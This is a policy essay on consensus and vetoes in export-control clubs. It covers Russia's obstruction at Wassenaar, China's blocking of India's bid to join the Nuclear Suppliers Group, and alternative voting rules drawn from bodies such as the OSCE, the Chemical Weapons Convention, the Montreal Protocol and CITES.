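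The loss of legitimacy is harder to measure. States outside Wassenaar, such as Singapore and Israel, have adopted controls similar to its lists, which came from a broad group and were not aimed at any country. The allies' new controls also formally apply to every destination, but the United States presumes approval of export licenses for its friends and refusal for its rivals, and it mainly wants to restrain China as a buyer. Other governments may reasonably see the new controls as one side's policy and feel less bound to follow them.

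The allies do not always agree about China either. In October 2023 the United States unilaterally extended its controls to two older generations of lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to WorldECR. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported on 30 November that the EU had told Washington not to impose its chip restrictions on Europe. A veto in Wassenaar would not have stopped the United States from acting alone, but Wassenaar gives smaller members an equal say over the common rules. Parallel controls leave more of that decision to whichever government has the most power over the others' companies.

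### Why Russia is still a member

Expelling Russia would require Russia's own agreement, so the other members would have to change the rules or ignore them. CSIS also warns that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members and lead to a "minus several" club. If India or Türkiye left in protest, for example, the allies would lose that country's commitments too.

The allies could instead leave together and found a new club. Some Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own, and American experts have suggested small groups modelled on the G7 that would include South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. But many national laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and governments would have to replace those references or keep relying on a club they had left. CSIS found that European governments also worried that a new club would explicitly target China and endanger their trade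 with it.

A new club would also need a sponsor, and the United States, which led the creation of Wassenaar, has become less interested in such cooperation. SIPRI reports that proposals for alternatives have made little progress, and it found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing clubs.

The workaround has made both options less urgent. Russia still formally accepts everything already on the Wassenaar lists. The allies keep Russia's commitments by staying, and they can add a few dozen controls of their own. They would gain little more by leaving unless Russia began to obstruct routine updates too.

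### When a veto is cheap

Russia's veto has done the allies fairly little harm because Russia is not a major supplier of the items it blocked. The allies make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, and ASML has no competitor for its most advanced lithography machines. China builds quantum computers, but a new entry would not have bound it because it is outside Wassenaar. The allies mainly lost the participation of the few members that have not copied their controls. Parallel controls would do far less against a rival that sells the item itself, as China did with the reactors at Chashma.

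The choice of items weakly supports this explanation. Quantum technologies, additive manufacturing, communications interception and drone jamming were all still pending at Wassenaar in late 2022. The EU's 2025 update added entries for the first two but not the others. Interception and jamming equipment probably comes from a wider range of countries, which would make controls by the allies alone less useful. But members may instead have failed to agree on the wording, or decided that existing entries were enough.

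The workaround also uses technical work done at Wassenaar. When the United States issued its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) said that there was already "broad technical agreement" on the controls among US partners. Earlier talks at Wassenaar had helped make that agreement possible, which probably helps explain how France, Britain and the United States produced such similar entries within eight months.

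Allied experts could do this work elsewhere, and probably already do some of it in private, but they would have to recreate an annual process that brings dozens of governments together. The EU has another reason to preserve Wassenaar. The Commission justifies the 500 series on the grounds that EU member states accepted those controls as Wassenaar members.

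## How China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016 and is still outside, mainly because China objects. The other 47 members cannot admit India without China's agreement. When Russia blocked new entries on the Wassenaar lists, by contrast, the other members could still adopt the same controls at home. Exclusion harms India less than it might seem, because NSG members have been free to sell it uranium and reactors since 2008.

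### Whether an applicant must belong to the NPT

The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to consider five factors, "among others", when a government applies:

- whether it can supply items on the control lists, or such items pass through its territory;
- whether it follows the group's guidelines;
- whether its national law gives effect to them;
- whether it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), one of five regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaties or an equivalent agreement, complies with it and, "as appropriate", accepts full-scope safeguards;
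- whether it supports international efforts against weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them.

India's main difficulty is with the fourth, NPT membership. The NPT recognises only the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and every other party promises not to have nuclear weapons. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by disarming. If NPT membership is compulsory, India cannot join the NSG while it keeps its weapons.

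The text does not make NPT membership compulsory, saying only that members "should" consider the factors. *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a study from IDSA, a research institute funded by India's defence ministry, quotes the procedure as saying that a state "must have adhered" to the guidelines to be eligible. The drafters could have used similarly strict wording for the NPT but did not.

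The United States relied on this reading in a confidential paper it sent to the other members in 2011. According to The Hindu's *It is sure India will place more facilities under IAEA safeguards*, the paper offered two ways to admit India. Members could rewrite the factors to fit India's situation or accept that a candidate need not meet all of them.

States outside the NPT, such as France, took part in the meetings that created the group in the 1970s. Argentina and Brazil entered the group in 1994 and 1996, each before joining the NPT, though both belonged to the Latin American regional treaty. None of these precedents quite fits India's case, because France could join the NPT as a recognised nuclear-weapon state whenever it chose, and Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons.

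NPT membership is therefore a factor in admission rather than a requirement, but this helps India less than it would like because the group decides by consensus. Any member can treat the factor as decisive, and the others cannot overrule it.

### The waiver of 2008

India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium produced with Canadian and American technology, prompted the main suppliers to begin meeting. After the NSG adopted its full-scope safeguards rule in 1992, members could sell India very little. The United States and India announced in July 2005 that they wanted to resume civil nuclear trade, and the NSG spent the next three years discussing an exception for India.

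NSG members agreed on an exemption for India in September 2008. India had promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to international inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the NSG's guidelines. In return, members may sell it nuclear items for use in the inspected facilities. They report approved sales to one another. In the text, reproduced in Nonproarchive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), members also ask the NSG's chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, but they give India no vote on them.

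The waiver had many critics. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2016), some American lawmakers and Western European members wanted India to do more first, including ratifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), but the Bush administration did not insist. Another criticism, made in an earlier Carnegie analysis (2011), was that the accompanying US agreement guaranteed India's fuel supply, which nobody had ever offered to the countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Imported fuel also leaves India more of its own uranium for bombs.

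China tried to stop the waiver, and IDSA's *India, the NSG, and the Chinese Impasse* (2016) says that it played a "forceful role" in the attempt. But the decision needed consensus, so China must have let the waiver through in the end. The other sceptics had given way under heavy American lobbying, and China probably did not want to be the last one left. The waiver also turned out to help China by weakening the other members' case against Chinese reactor sales to Pakistan.

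### Two applications in May 2016

President Obama promised in November 2010 to support India's entry to all four supplier clubs "in a phased manner", as Biswas, an Indian analyst, records. NSG members discussed India's relationship with the group at every plenary from 2011, but India did not apply until mid-May 2016. Pakistan, which has also never signed the NPT, declared on 18 May that it would follow the group's guidelines and applied the next day, according to IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership*.

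The NSG's chair, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, arranged an extraordinary meeting in Vienna for 9 June, two weeks before the regular plenary in Seoul. Kimball (2016), in *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*, describes the letters sent beforehand. On 3 June the US secretary of state, John Kerry, asked several doubtful governments "not to block consensus" on India. On 7 June China's ambassador in Vienna wrote to Grossi, objecting to any formal discussion of the two applications in Vienna or Seoul. He argued that the group needed more discussion before it could review any particular state outside the NPT.

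The Seoul plenary met on 23 and 24 June. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that China spent five hours of the first day raising technical objections to putting India's candidature on the agenda. That evening members held a three-hour session on non-NPT states in general, and around 30 governments spoke in India's favour. Meanwhile, Prime Minister Narendra Modi was in Tashkent asking President Xi Jinping for his support. The plenary ended the next day with a statement that members had discussed the participation of non-NPT states and would keep discussing it.

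### A veto on the agenda

China has kept India out of the NSG without having to vote against it. An NSG plenary needs consensus on its agenda as well as on its decisions, so any member can prevent a decision from coming up by objecting to the agenda item. Wang Qun, the head of the Chinese delegation, told reporters that India's membership had never been on the agenda. In an interview published by China's Foreign Ministry, he said that no country had therefore been for or against it. This was true in a narrow sense, but China itself had asked the chair to keep the applications off the agenda.

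India's foreign ministry complained of "procedural hurdles persistently raised by one country", according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership*. A procedural objection is harder to attack than a refusal, because China could say it had nothing against India and was only asking members to agree on general criteria before considering candidates. Russia, by contrast, has offered no public argument for keeping Montenegro out of Wassenaar.

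Asking for criteria first also gives every member an extra veto, because members need consensus to adopt the criteria and again to decide whether India meets them. China can ask for more work on any draft it dislikes, with no deadline, and can still find that India falls short after accepting the criteria.

Chinese officials were inconsistent about whether the criteria could change. On 21 June the spokesperson Hua Chunying said that the door was open to states outside the NPT and that members should concentrate on whether to change the criteria. Three days later Wang said that NPT membership was a "must", which ruled out the negotiation that Hua's statement had invited. China may have been keeping both positions available, or Hua may just have been more diplomatic.

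### The case for keeping India out

China's argument is a serious one, even if its motives were mixed. Most NPT parties gave up the option of nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty promises them access to civil nuclear technology. India refused that bargain, built weapons, and since 2008 has had much of that access anyway. If it joined the NSG, it would also help set the rules for selling reactors and fuel to countries that did renounce nuclear weapons. A government wondering whether to stay in the treaty could reasonably conclude that India had made the better choice by staying out.

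Wang said that if members kept making exceptions to the NPT, "the system will collapse". He pointed out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and the diplomacy over North Korea both depended on the treaty for their legal basis. It is harder to tell Iran that the treaty's limits are not negotiable if the main suppliers have just waived them for a friendly country.

The demand for general criteria is also sound. If members admit India because the United States campaigned for it, the next candidate with a powerful patron can expect the same treatment. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2016), published before India applied, argued that the NSG needed a policy on states outside the NPT, partly because some members wanted India in for reasons unrelated to nuclear trade controls. In *Joining the Club*, Ayres acknowledges that eighteen senior nonproliferation experts opposed an exception for India,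 but disagrees with them.

The NSG's guidelines also posed a practical problem, because they distinguish between nuclear-weapon states and all others. In 2008 members had agreed that the waiver did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state, and a diplomat told Kimball that admitting India would force the group to reconsider its definition of the term.

China is an awkward advocate for this argument because it has kept building reactors in Pakistan despite the safeguards rule. It also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions, adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024, that SIPRI (2025) cites as expressing developing countries' criticism of export controls. The resolutions are based on the right to peaceful technology under the NPT, so they don't contradict China's stance on India, but they make it doubtful that strict supply rules are China's main concern. China's record doesn't make the argument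 wrong, however, and several governments with no stake in Pakistan also made it.

### India's reply

India answers that the NSG exists to control exports and should judge a candidate on what it exports. According to IDSA, India passed a law against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction in 2005 and brought its control list into line with the NSG's. It also promised not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that do not already have it, which is not among the NSG's membership factors.

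IDSA's best example is France. In 1974 a French company contracted to build Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium. France was outside the NPT, so the treaty did not oblige it to refuse, but IDSA says France ended the deal in 1978 because of its participation in the NSG. If that is right, membership of a supplier club can restrain a state that the treaty does not bind, which is a good reason to admit such a state.

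India also says that its position is compatible with the NPT, which it will not sign because it regards the treaty as discriminatory. When members insist on signature, Indian officials quote the 2008 waiver, which describes the decision on India as contributing to the "widest possible implementation" of the treaty's provisions.

The weakest part of India's case was its appeal to climate change. India's foreign ministry said membership would help the country get 40 per cent of its generating capacity from non-fossil sources by 2030. But the waiver already allowed India to import reactors and fuel, and Wang replied that China would be willing to cooperate with India on nuclear energy.

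Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, rejected both governments' tests. He opposed requiring NPT membership because he thought a state's conduct mattered more than its signature. But he thought requiring only good export controls was too low a standard, because the NSG would then have to overlook new members' growing arsenals. He wanted the NSG to consider whether a candidate had signed the CTBT and was willing to negotiate a ban on producing bomb material.

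### Pakistan's claim to equal treatment

Pakistan asks to be judged by the same criteria as India. Both countries refused to join the NPT, tested weapons in May 1998, and have declared that they follow the NSG's guidelines. Pakistani critics do not accept India's waiver as proof of better conduct because they regard it as a favour granted at American insistence, as a commentary in The Express Tribune puts it.

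Pakistan's difficulty is its history as a supplier. A. Q. Khan, who led its uranium enrichment programme, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. IDSA calls comparing Pakistan with India unfair, citing the network, Pakistan's nuclear trade with China and its reluctance about a treaty to end the production of bomb material. An export control group could hardly ignore the network, but a country with this record is arguably the one whose exports members should most want under common rules.

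Krepon saw almost no enthusiasm for Pakistan's candidacy outside China, but he called China's support for it a "smart move". If India had been the only applicant, members could have treated its admission as a single exception for a large democracy. Because Pakistan had also applied, they needed criteria to distinguish the two. Governments that were uneasy about India on principle could then side with China on procedure without supporting Pakistan. This also meant that China, which Krepon says dislikes acting alone, was not isolated.

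### Grossi's nine commitments

Grossi's successor as chair, Song Young-wan of South Korea, asked him to look for a compromise. In November 2016 members continued what the Arms Control Association calls a "two-step" process, and on 6 December Grossi circulated a two-page draft. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* reproduces its nine points. An applicant outside the NPT would have to:

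- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from the others, declare them, and accept safeguards and an Additional Protocol on them (four of the nine points);
- keep imported nuclear items out of uninspected facilities;
- conduct no nuclear explosive test;
- describe its plans in support of the CTBT;
- work towards the elimination of nuclear weapons;
- join a consensus of all the other members on any later application from a state outside the NPT.

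The Arms Control Association objected that India had already promised nearly all of this in 2008. The draft did not require India to sign the CTBT, although every existing NSG member had done so. If a member tested a weapon, the others would consult, which could lead to a halt in nuclear trade or the end of its membership. Japan had just obtained more from India in a bilateral agreement, under which a test would automatically suspend cooperation. The draft's threat of removal was also rather weak, since the member that had tested could presumably veto its own removal.

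Pakistan complained instead that it would have to meet the same conditions as India, but membership would not entitle it to buy reactors from other members because the full-scope safeguards rule would still apply to it. To buy them, it would need a second consensus decision granting it a waiver like India's. India could also claim to have met the conditions already and join first.

CRSS's *Setback for India As Consensus Eludes NSG Meeting*, a Pakistani account, reports that members disagreed sharply about Grossi's proposals and quotes a Pakistani official as saying that the position of a growing number of them "suits us". Nobody seems to have produced a better draft. The terms had to be easy enough for India to accept without giving anything up, but demanding enough for the sceptics to say that India had earned its place, and it may be impossible to write terms that do both.

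### Whether China was the only obstacle

Indian officials said in 2016 that one country had blocked India's admission. Indian sources told The Wire that 38 members had backed India and that seven or eight had asked for a transparent, non-discriminatory process. The Wire said such questions had come from Brazil, Ireland, Austria, New Zealand, Turkey and Switzerland, which had assured Modi of its support earlier that month. Kimball's diplomatic sources also said that some governments that publicly favoured India had joined China in calling for more consultation.

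These figures are hard to interpret, because a veto by one member lets others avoid taking a position. A government that doubts India's case but wants to sell India aircraft can announce its support, knowing that China will object anyway. A government that favours India can ask principled questions for the same reason. Nobody can know how the six would have acted if China had stopped objecting.

India's applications to other supplier clubs give some indication. The MTCR admitted India on 27 June 2016, three days after the Seoul plenary ended. The six governments that had raised questions in Seoul all belong to the MTCR, and none blocked India's admission. Wassenaar admitted India in December 2017, and the Australia Group did so in January 2018. China belongs to none of the three. Wassenaar's members, including Russia, admitted India although the club's published factors for admission include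 adherence to the NPT.

The NSG is much more closely tied to the NPT than the other clubs are, so a government could welcome India to the MTCR and still have sincere doubts about admitting it to the NSG. But governments with similar doubts in 2008 gave way under American pressure. Although other governments also had objections, China was probably the only one that would have held out.

India also had some difficulty joining the MTCR. According to press reports, Italy blocked its application at the club's plenary in October 2015, apparently because India was holding an Italian marine. He was one of two accused of killing two Indian fishermen in 2012 while guarding an oil tanker. An Indian court let him go home at the end of May 2016, and the period for objections to India's application expired in early June without one.

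Italy blocked India despite being on good terms with it and with the rest of the club, so rivals are not the only members that use vetoes. Italy's veto was easier to resolve than China's because Italy wanted something specific that India could give. China demands that India join the NPT, which India cannot do without disarming. Unofficially, China reportedly also wants Pakistan admitted, which India cannot bring about by itself.

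### Ten years of continuing discussion

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public Statement of the 2018 NSG Plenary* (2018) said that discussions were continuing on the applications and on the participation of states outside the NPT. Members repeated this wording almost unchanged in 2019 and in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public Statement of the 2021 NSG Plenary* (2021). In 2023 they again failed to reach consensus on India, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), which names China as the main opponent.

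The group has since stopped discussing the subject in its public accounts. The chair's short statement on the July 2025 plenary, published by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, does not mention India or the NPT question. Neither does Tropepi (2026), a review of the group's work since 2022 that an Argentine ambassador gave at the NPT conference in May. Members may still be discussing it in private, but there is no sign of progress.

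India is still seeking membership. When Modi visited Slovakia in June 2026, the Slovak government reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's bid, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India can easily get such statements, but they make no difference while China objects.

### What exclusion costs

India can buy most of what it needs. After the waiver, it signed nuclear agreements with several countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Kazakhstan and Russia. A new deal in July gives India access to Australia's uranium reserves, the largest known in the world, according to Mukherji (2026) in *Can Australian uranium fuel India’s nuclear future without sparking arms race?*. A law India passed in late 2025 makes it easier for American companies to enter its nuclear market, according to EurAsian Times' *China’s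 “Nuclear Veto” Remains India’s Greatest NSG Obstacle*.

India lacks a vote on the NSG's rules. In 2011, for example, the NSG made NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, and India could not stop it. India could not have blocked a tightening of its waiver either, though a friendly member could have done so on its behalf. Membership would also recognize India as a responsible nuclear power. That status may be what India wants most, and a waiver cannot provide it.

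The NSG's existing members lose a little too, because India does not receive their notices of refused exports. The group also has no role in checking that adherents keep their promises, though it does little to check its members either. India already applies the guidelines, so admitting it would add almost nothing to their coverage.

Admitting India could reduce depth slightly. The European Leadership Network warned before the 2023 plenary that more members would complicate decisions, and that tensions had already made the guidelines and lists difficult to amend. India would probably support most technical updates. It would be less likely to accept new conditions on states outside the NPT, and as a member it could block them.

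Because of the waiver, exclusion does India little practical harm. India's supporters have therefore had little reason to offer China anything for its consent, which has allowed the dispute to last.

### India's vote on Pakistan

If India joined first, Pakistan would need India's consent to follow. India could refuse indefinitely, much as China has refused India, and could cite the Khan network as its reason. China would then be unable to bring in Pakistan, its partner. China therefore has a reason to want the two applications decided together, whatever it thinks of the NPT.

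Grossi's last commitment was meant to address this by having India promise to join a consensus of "all other" members on Pakistan's application. But any other government could have released India from the promise by objecting to the application, and several might well have done so. Even if everyone else had agreed, India could have broken the promise without losing its vote.

Members could avoid the problem by admitting India and Pakistan on the same day. The NSG has admitted several applicants together before: China, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta all joined in 2004. But Pakistan's bid has little support, and governments that might accept India on its record would also have to accept the Khan network's home country. Both states could then veto the group's decisions, including those on what members may sell to South Asia.

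## Rules that would include a rival without giving it a full veto

Every NSG member has a veto, so India and Pakistan would each gain one by joining. Other international bodies have included difficult states on different terms. Most of their rules would stop a single objector from keeping an item off a control list, but a powerful rival has good reason to refuse the stricter rules.

### Adherents without a vote

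A club can leave the rival outside and ask it to apply the rules anyway. The MTCR encourages every country to do this. It publishes its guidelines and control list, along with a handbook that explains what the listed equipment does and what it looks like. In a message for its 35th anniversary, the MTCR named Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents. NTI adds Cyprus, and counts Israel among several states that have adhered less formally.

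Adherent status can be vague. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* describes China as a voluntary adherent since 2004, but NTI says the members recognise four adherents, and China is not one of them. An adherent cannot block anything, but it can ignore any update it dislikes.

India's 2008 waiver from the NSG gave it trade and consultation on rule changes, which is probably close to the most a state can get without a vote. India still applied for membership. A rival that mainly wants trade might accept a similar bargain, but Russia would not, because it values its say over Wassenaar's lists.

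### Consensus minus one

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the OSCE, brought together both sides of the Cold War and has worked by consensus since 1973. In January 1992, during the war in Yugoslavia, its ministers agreed on an exception. According to the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992), the other states could act without the consent of "the State concerned" in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. They could take only political steps outside that state's territory.

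They used the rule later that year to suspend Yugoslavia from decision-making. In *The Consensus Rule*, a brief for the US Helsinki Commission, Schlager (2020) gives two reasons why they had not used it since. Many governments regard it as an extraordinary step that conflicts with the aim of keeping every state in the discussions. An accused state can also usually find at least one ally, which is enough to block action because every state except the accused has to agree.

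A supplier club that copied this rule could still not add a new laser to its list over an objection. None of the clubs obliges its members to accept new entries, so a member that blocks one has not violated anything. The club would need a broader version that let it override any single objector on any proposal. Even then, a rival with one reliable friend would keep its veto. ("Wassenaar minus one" needs no such rule, despite its name, because governments adopt those controls under their own laws.)

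Russia accepted the 1992 rule weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, when it probably did not expect the rule to be used against it. A government that already expects accusations would be harder to persuade to accept one like it.

### Suspending a member

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, can take away a member's vote. The statute of the Council of Europe (1949) allows its Committee of Ministers to suspend a state that has seriously violated the rule of law or human rights. The Committee may then ask the state to withdraw and end its membership if it refuses.

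The Committee used this power for the first time on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia lost its seats in the Committee and the Parliamentary Assembly but kept most of its duties. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1 on legal and financial consequences of the suspension* (2022) still required it to pay its contributions and obey the European Convention on Human Rights. Its officials could attend meetings about court judgments against Russia but not vote.

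A supplier club would like this result, in which the obstructive member loses its veto but keeps its obligations, but it lasted less than three weeks. On 15 March Russia gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe. The lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras quotes its complaint that EU and NATO countries had turned the organisation into an "anti-Russia policy tool" in *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022). Russia's withdrawal would have taken effect at the end of the year, but the Council's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022) ended its membership on 16 March.

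Suspension also requires a vote that the accused state cannot block. Lawyers have debated how large a majority the Council of Europe needs, but Völkerrechtsblog's *The Closing Door in Strasbourg* points out that it cannot require unanimity. The League of Nations and the Arab League required unanimity among the other members, so a single ally could protect the accused. CSIS found few cases of such bodies shutting out a state, one of them Mercosur's suspension of Venezuela in 2016.

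If Wassenaar could suspend Russia, Russia would probably leave, and the others would lose its commitment to the existing lists. Suspension is therefore more useful as a threat to a member that values its seat. A candidate might accept a suspension rule more readily than majority voting, because suspension applies only after serious misconduct. But the candidate would want a fair hearing. Magliveras criticises the Council of Europe's procedure for allowing neither a reply nor an appeal.

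### Majority votes

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its list of banned and restricted chemicals even if a member objects. A change passes if the Executive Council, a smaller body elected from the membership, recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member does object, the annual conference of all members takes up the change. The conference first tries for consensus, and after a 24-hour delay it can decide by a two-thirds vote.

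Members used this procedure after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The agent was not on the list, so that October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals that included it. Russia made a rival proposal in November. The Council recommended the first proposal in January 2019 and voted down Russia's in February. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, says that Russia then objected to the January decision and Burundi to the February one, so both proposals went to the conference.

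The four sponsoring governments held talks over the following months, and Russia revised its text. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals, as the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) records. No vote was needed. According to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), the chair passed both with one strike of the gavel and delegates applauded. The changes became binding on every member 180 days after the formal notice.

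Russia's objection delayed the listing by about seven months but could not stop it. The prospect of losing a vote probably encouraged Russia to negotiate, although Russia also got most of its own proposal adopted. This is only one case, and China Daily quotes the organisation's head as saying that members had never updated the list before. The convention had by then been in force for 22 years, so majority voting does not guarantee that a list keeps up with technology.

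A state that expects to lose one vote can also cause trouble over other decisions. At the same conference, Russia and China opposed the budget. The United States accused them of trying to obstruct a 2018 decision to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. It called for a roll-call vote, which it could do because the convention also allows votes on budgets.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, gives blocs of states more protection. The current version of *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, lets members tighten limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds all members, including those that voted against it. The third edition of the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes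 the limits agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 as binding on all parties in this way.

The protocol originally weighted votes by market size. In the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2*, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. A later amendment, also published by UNEP, replaced this requirement with the two-bloc rule. A supplier club could instead weight votes by production. A rival that made 17 per cent of the world's supply could not block a control alone, but one that made more than half could. That would be sensible, because a control will not work if the largest producer rejects it.

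However, the protocol's binding votes apply only to substances it already controls. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A similar rule in Wassenaar would let members tighten the limits in an existing entry over Russia's objection, but it would not let them commit Russia to a new entry on quantum computers.

The 1987 text also scheduled a deeper cut. From July 1998, production and consumption of the main substances had to fall to half their 1986 level unless two-thirds of the members, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A single objector could not stop the cut, because it required no further decision. Supplier clubs would find this hard to copy because they cannot list technologies that have not been invented yet, while the protocol's members already knew which chemicals they wanted to reduce.

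### Opting out of new entries

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, combines majority voting with a right to opt out. Its members can add a species to the main lists by a two-thirds vote, according to InforMEA's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*. The listing takes effect after 90 days, except for states that have entered a reservation. The other members treat such a state as a non-member for trade in that species.

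The deadline has caused disputes. After the 2016 conference, four reservations arrived late, and Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's official records, planned to accept them if no member objected. CITES's *Reservations with respect to amendments to Appendices I and II* (2019) argues that late reservations create legal uncertainty because traders and officials need to know which rules apply. A committee of members agreed that the 90-day limit should be firm. A supplier club would need a similar deadline to prevent a member from accepting a control and then opting out when a large order arrived.

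A CITES member that opts out of a rule by entering a reservation still faces constraints, because buyers belong to the convention too. An importing member can accept its shipments if they come with documents comparable to the usual permits. A supplier club has less power over a member that opts out, because most of the buyers that concern its members are outside the club and don't ask to see an export licence.

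A rival would therefore find an opt-out easy to accept, but it would not have to control the items it opted out of. The other members would still be better off than under the present workaround. In Wassenaar today, India and Türkiye need to control quantum computers only if they choose to copy the allies' rules. With an opt-out, they would be committed unless they formally refused, and a government with no strong view might not bother to refuse. The new entry would also be a formal decision of the club, so the EU could copy it without stretching the interpretation of its law, and members would share notices of refused sales.

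### Different rules for different decisions

A club can also require consensus for some decisions but not others. The Council of Europe requires unanimity to make recommendations to governments, two-thirds of all members to admit a state, and a simple majority to decide procedure. A state can abstain without blocking a unanimous decision because only the votes cast are counted, though a majority of all members must still vote in favor.

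The Arms Control Association has suggested that the MTCR use majority or two-thirds votes for some decisions. If the NSG had decided procedure by majority vote, China could not have kept India's application off the agenda in 2016 and would have had to oppose India openly. If admission had required a two-thirds vote, India would have needed 32 of the 48 members. Indian sources counted 38 in its favour, though some of those members might not have voted for it.

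States would also argue about which rule applies. A study by IAI, an Italian research institute, calls the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule, which distinguishes procedural from substantive questions, "delicate and controversial". The Council of Europe settles doubtful cases by a two-thirds vote. This prevents deadlock, but it also lets the majority decide when a minority has a veto.

### Forty-one in favour, one against

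Suppose a club with 42 members, like Wassenaar, votes on adding a sensor to its control list. Forty-one members vote in favor and one votes against.

| Rule | Does the entry pass? | Whom does it bind? | What can the objector still do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, as now | No | Nobody | Object again next year |
| Adherent status, with the objector outside the club | Yes | The 41 | Ignore the entry and keep exporting |
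| Consensus minus one, as written in 1992 | No, because blocking an entry is not a gross violation | Nobody | Object again next year |
| Consensus minus one, extended to control lists | Yes | All 42 | Find one ally and block the next entry |
| Suspension | Yes, if the others have already suspended the objector | The 41, and in principle the suspended state | Leave the club |
| Two-thirds majority | Yes, since 28 votes are enough | All 42 | Bargain before the vote, obstruct other business or leave |
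| Two-thirds majority, with a majority in each of two blocs | Yes, if most of the objector's bloc supports it | All 42 | Win over half of either bloc |
| Two-thirds majority with an opt-out | Yes | The 41 | Opt out by the deadline and keep exporting |
| Separate rules | Only if new entries do not need unanimity | All 42 if it passes | Argue that the entry needs unanimity |

The Montreal Protocol's system appears here as if it also covered new items, which it does not.

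In a supplier club, letting one of 42 members opt out of a new control would produce nearly the same coverage as binding all of them by majority vote. The clubs' rules are political promises, and each government issues its own licences. A state that lost a vote on controlling a sensor, for example, could add it to its national list and then approve every sale. An opt-out would also show the other members which state they could not rely on. Majority voting works better in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because that is a treaty with inspectors.

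### Why a rival would refuse to be outvoted

A powerful state has little reason to join a body that can outvote it on security. At least 33 Wassenaar members, nearly all of them American allies, have adopted export controls on quantum computers outside the club's decisions. A two-thirds vote would require 28 members, or 29 if China joined. Those 33 could therefore pass anything they agreed on, even if Russia, China and every other member opposed it.

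Russia and China both accepted two-thirds voting in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has more than 190 members, many of them aligned with neither side. A large country can therefore hope to assemble a blocking third. Both countries also gained from the treaty because it bans chemical weapons for everyone. In a supplier club, a member that loses a vote might have to promise to restrict exports to a friendly government, or help create a control that the others then use against it.

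A rival would have a better chance of blocking an entry if the members voted in two blocs. Suppose the 33 formed one bloc and the other nine members formed the second, and an entry needed a majority in both. Five of the nine would have to support an entry, so Russia could block it by winning over four others from a group that includes India, South Africa and Türkiye, but also Ukraine and South Korea. Russia would have to persuade other governments that the entry was a bad idea, which it does not have to do now.

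Existing clubs can change the consensus rule only by consensus, and the same is true of the OSCE. In 1994 its parliamentary assembly proposed "approximate consensus", under which a decision would need the support of 90 per cent of members and of financial contributors. *The Consensus Rule* explains that the organisation still worked by full consensus in 2020. Schlager thinks members are unlikely to give up consensus on the budget, new members or new commitments. If they gave it up only on lesser matters, a state that lost a vote could retaliate by blocking the budget.

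The best time to change the rules is therefore before a rival joins. The Australia Group, which includes neither Russia nor China, could adopt majority voting now if its members agreed. But they would give up their own vetoes, and the United States might dislike being outvoted as much as China would.

A club that cannot change its rules can ask applicants for promises before admitting them. In January 1992 the CSCE admitted ten former Soviet republics, each of which had accepted all existing commitments by letter. According to the CSCE, each republic also promised in its letter to agree to the admission of every other state on former Soviet territory. Armenia and Azerbaijan, then fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, both signed, and because they entered together, neither could keep the other out. In his draft, Grossi asked India for a similar promise about Pakistan, but India would have joined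 first and could have broken it.

### What the others could offer in return

A rival that gives up part of its veto will want something in return, and the most attractive offer is access to the members' technology. The United States already lets exporters skip individual licences for some items if the destination has equivalent controls, and a club could extend this to every member that applies the club's control list. The allies could offer this for goods that the rival already makes and that both sides want to keep from third countries, but they would not offer it for goods they want to keep from the rival. Money may matter more to a poorer candidate, and the Montreal Protocol has a fund to help developing countries meet their obligations.

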